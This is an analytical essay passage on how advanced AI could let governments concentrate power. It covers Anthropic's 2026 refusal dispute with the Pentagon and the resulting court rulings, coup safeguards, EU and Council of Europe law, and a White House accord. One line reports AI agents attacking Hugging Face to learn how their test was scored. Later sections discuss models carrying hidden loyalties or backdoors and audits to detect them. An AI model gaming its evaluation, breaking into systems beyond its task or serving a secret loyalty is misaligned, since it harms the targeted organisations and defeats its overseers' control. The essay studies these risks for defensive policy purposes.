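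Governments could also have very little time to correct a mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a twentieth century that runs ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote that if they'd had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

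AI agents could start a crisis between rival states without orders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to learn how their test was scored. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government might have mistaken the attack for American sabotage.

### Signs that a decisive advantage is near

No public evidence up to late November 2026 suggests that any state has a decisive advantage. Some developments would be much stronger evidence than another record on a benchmark:

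- AI agents repeatedly take over large networks while skilled people with good AI of their own are defending them, and the defenders can't restore service for weeks.
- A nuclear power suddenly builds many more launchers, changes how its submarines patrol or prepares to fire on warning, which would suggest that it no longer trusts its hiding places.
- A major country changes an important policy to regain access to foreign models or chips, because it has tried the alternatives and they don't work.
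- The leader's models improve faster each month while its rivals' do not, on tests that neither side chose, and its factories start to produce new weapons at a similar pace.

The last of these would be the hardest to detect, because a state pulling ahead would have good reason to keep its best models secret. Outsiders might notice only that the leading companies had stopped selling their newest models but kept buying chips.

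## Who can refuse or restrain a government?

If one government gained a long lead in AI, other states might be unable to stop it, so its own officials, courts and suppliers would matter more as checks on it. Officials can delay or leak an order only until AI replaces them. A government that doesn't build its own AI depends on suppliers, who can also refuse. Anthropic refused in early 2026, and its dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of what such a refusal achieves.

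### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, under looser terms than those for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill people without human approval.

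In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude could not yet handle lethal weapons reliably enough. Better AI might be reliable enough for weapons, but it would strengthen his argument about the law because it could do more with Americans' information.

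On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that might let an enemy into military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat as essential a product he had threatened to label a security risk.

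Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, also on social media, and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The federal personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and other agencies followed within a week. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

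### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The government's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it can't see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon is running it.

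Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in the other case. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person" and doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought they didn't matter under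 the law.

Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its public statements.

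Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, but Katsas wrote that it could enforce them through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic couldn't change the copy of Claude that the Pentagon already had but could train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon could then test that version before using it, though testing might not reveal every refusal.

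Katsas's reasoning could apply well beyond this dispute, for example to a company that trained its models to refuse to help with a coup, because that would also limit what they do. The Pentagon could answer that it asked only for lawful uses, and a coup isn't lawful. But a plotter would probably claim that his orders were legal. To avoid helping him, a model would have to detect the lie and be able to refuse an order from its commander.

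### Where the case stands

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's ruling against the other designation still stands.

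On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed a full-court rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

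### Who should decide

The government's best argument is the democratic one that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and that a company able to forbid a lawful military use for a good reason could also do so for a bad reason. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception. If a swarm of drones attacked a warship too quickly for its crew to approve each shot, a ban on autonomous weapons might rule out the only setting that could save them.

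In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects when a company supplies a vital system but keeps control over its lawful use. People who worry about AI-enabled coups have reason to take this objection seriously, because a supplier's leaders could make the system secretly loyal to themselves.

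Anthropic's best argument is that limiting the government to "lawful" uses can be a very weak restriction. Its own restriction on surveillance would matter most where the law doesn't yet address what AI makes possible. An agency could buy phone location data, combine it with public posts and have AI list everyone who attends both a particular church and anti-government protests. Each step might be legal because Congress never expected anyone to be able to do this for the whole country. Anthropic also said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

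The Pentagon has sometimes described the restrictions as broader than they were. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. But RedState, a conservative site that called the ruling a significant win for the administration, reports that Anthropic had allowed that use.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but doesn't think a contract or a company should settle the matter. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) writes for the group that companies should not be penalised for refusing to conduct mass surveillance. He also notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

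The EFF's position seems right whether one sides with Anthropic or the Pentagon. The public had no say in Anthropic's restrictions, and the company could drop them at the next renewal or under a new chief executive. The Pentagon's promise to obey the law protects people only from what the law forbids. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would cover every supplier and agency, and voters could change it.

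### How much the refusal achieved

The refusal did little to stop the Pentagon from getting AI. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models during the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Much like General Xu in 1989, Anthropic could refuse, but the Pentagon could find a replacement. If every leading company had kept the same two restrictions, the refusal would have been more like the Leipzig militiamen's, and the Pentagon would have had to give way, build its own AI or force a company to cooperate.

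The refusal still had some value, because it made the Pentagon's demand public and forced the government to defend its response in court. But the Pentagon may only have wanted to avoid giving any supplier a veto, and none of this shows that it was planning mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company could afford that risk, and it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on military contracts might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before anyone outside heard about them.

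A supplier in an autocracy would find it far harder to refuse its government. A Chinese company, for example, could hardly publish its objections, sue the military and win even one case.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that don't depend on one company's ethics. They want AI developers and governments to set rules for legitimate use. Developers would train their models not to help with coups and write the same limit into their government contracts. Governments would ban the use of government AI systems for partisan advantage and make sure no single person could direct enough military AI to seize power.

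These rules would bind a head of state only if a legislature made them law and somebody could enforce them against him. Such a law would also help with the problem in Katsas's ruling. If Congress required every military model to refuse an order to surround the Capitol, the supplier would no longer be setting that limit itself, and the Pentagon could hardly treat the supplier's compliance with the law as a security risk.

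Davidson and colleagues also want outside experts to audit models for secret loyalties. Questioning a model may not reveal a secret loyalty, so an audit law would have to guarantee access to training records, including those of government laboratories. Auditors would also have to recheck the model after an army adapted it, because someone could add a loyalty then.

A third safeguard is to share access to the best AI among several bodies. If only the president's staff had it, they could produce legal arguments and security assessments faster than anyone could check them. A parliamentary committee or a court with an equally good model could keep up. But either would still need police or soldiers to enforce its findings, so sharing access protects better against an elected leader who bends the rules than against one who already has an automated army.

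Finally, armies could buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose that each supplier's systems have an independent 10 percent chance of hiding a loyalty to the same plotter. An army with one supplier then has a 10 percent chance that all its systems are disloyal. With three suppliers the chance falls to 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one of them is disloyal rises to about 27 percent. Using three suppliers is therefore safer only if the other two-thirds of the force could defeat a disloyal third. (The figures are invented, and suppliers who copied each other's models would not be independent.)

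Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to betray a government, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that refuses its demands. The Anthropic dispute shows this drawback, which this calculation leaves out. Having several suppliers restrains both the companies and the government only if every supplier must follow the same legal limits.

### European bans and their exemptions

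The European Union's AI Act limits how governments can use AI. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, where people are rated by their behaviour or character and then treated badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. It also bans using biometric data, such as faces, to work out someone's political opinions or religion. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority normally has to approve each use first.

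These bans apply to governments as well as companies. But the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. A spy agency could therefore run a system that would be illegal for a police force. The ban on live face recognition also doesn't cover matching faces in recorded footage, which the Act allows under looser conditions. Belarus used this kind of matching to find people who had joined protest marches.

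National regulators enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities, so the penalties are weakest against the state. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said the law violated the Act.

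The Act has no force in China or Russia. Inside the EU, its bans also apply to uses of open models, so a police force there can't avoid them by downloading one.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must protect human rights and democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, when they use AI. But they don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these are still supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence. A conference of the governments that have joined the treaty reviews how they carry it out, and no court can enforce it directly.

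An older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has a court and has had more effect on surveillance. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court ruled that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression. Moscow police had used face recognition to track him down after he travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. But the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had then passed a law against carrying out such judgments, and nobody could make the government obey this one.

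### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

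Under the accord, an outside auditor with enough access might still discover that a company's leader had given a model a secret loyalty. But the accord does not restrain a president, because it puts duties on the companies and not on the government that buys from them.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton, whom Gizmodo described as the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". If that job includes overseeing the accord, Clayton would check the companies' safeguards while also leading the agencies most likely to want AI for surveillance.

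| Restraint | Who enforces it? | Does it bind the government? | Does it reach autocracies? | Does it reach models anyone can download? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's terms of use | The supplier, perhaps with help from courts | Only while the government needs that supplier | Rarely | Hardly, since the supplier can't cut off a copy |
| Davidson and colleagues' safeguards | Developers, legislatures and auditors | Only if a legislature makes them law | No | Not once someone retrains the model |
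| EU AI Act bans | National regulators and courts | Yes, except for national security and defence | No | Yes, when someone uses them in the EU |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI | The governments themselves | Yes, after ratification, with similar exemptions | Not China or Russia | Yes, when a government that has ratified it uses them |
| White House accord | The companies and their auditors | No | No | At most, those the six companies release |

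The exemptions cover much of the activity that creates this danger. A ruler who wanted to watch his opponents or automate his army would call it national security or defence. Governments have ordinary reasons for the exemptions, since they don't want to reveal their spying methods to a regulator. But a parliamentary committee or court meeting in secret could check these uses without publishing them, so secrecy doesn't require a complete exemption.

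### What each view would accept

People who think AI could let rulers stop relying on other humans would accept nearly all of Davidson and colleagues' proposals. They would prioritize keeping enough human soldiers and police to stop a coup, because the other safeguards work only if someone can enforce them. They could support the EU's bans but would want to end the exemption for armies, where they see the greatest danger.

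Those who expect rulers to stay dependent on people would do more to protect the people who can refuse. That could mean laws against punishing officials who question an order, and safe ways for engineers to report tampering. They would also want citizens to be able to appeal an AI's decisions, since they expect many of its accusations to be wrong. They see less need for rules on robot armies, because they doubt such armies will work without people any time soon.

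Supporters of democracies leading in AI could accept strict limits at home, such as those Amodei proposes, but they would resist limits on foreign intelligence or defence that China didn't have to follow. Their critics would ask for binding law before the next generation of AI arrives.

People who think no government could control the most capable AI would say that rules about who may command it do not address the main danger. They would want limits on building such systems at all, and inspections to check that other states kept to the same limits. They might also oppose sharing access widely or buying from several suppliers, because both would put dangerous systems into more hands.

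Audits with full access to training records are probably the easiest safeguard for all four to accept. Auditors could use the same inspection to look for a loyalty to a president, a change made by a disloyal engineer, a foreign backdoor or an aim the AI developed by itself. Keeping people in charge of force would be harder to agree on. A government can open its laboratories to auditors without weakening its army, but if it keeps human soldiers while a rival automates, it may have to accept slower weapons and more casualties.
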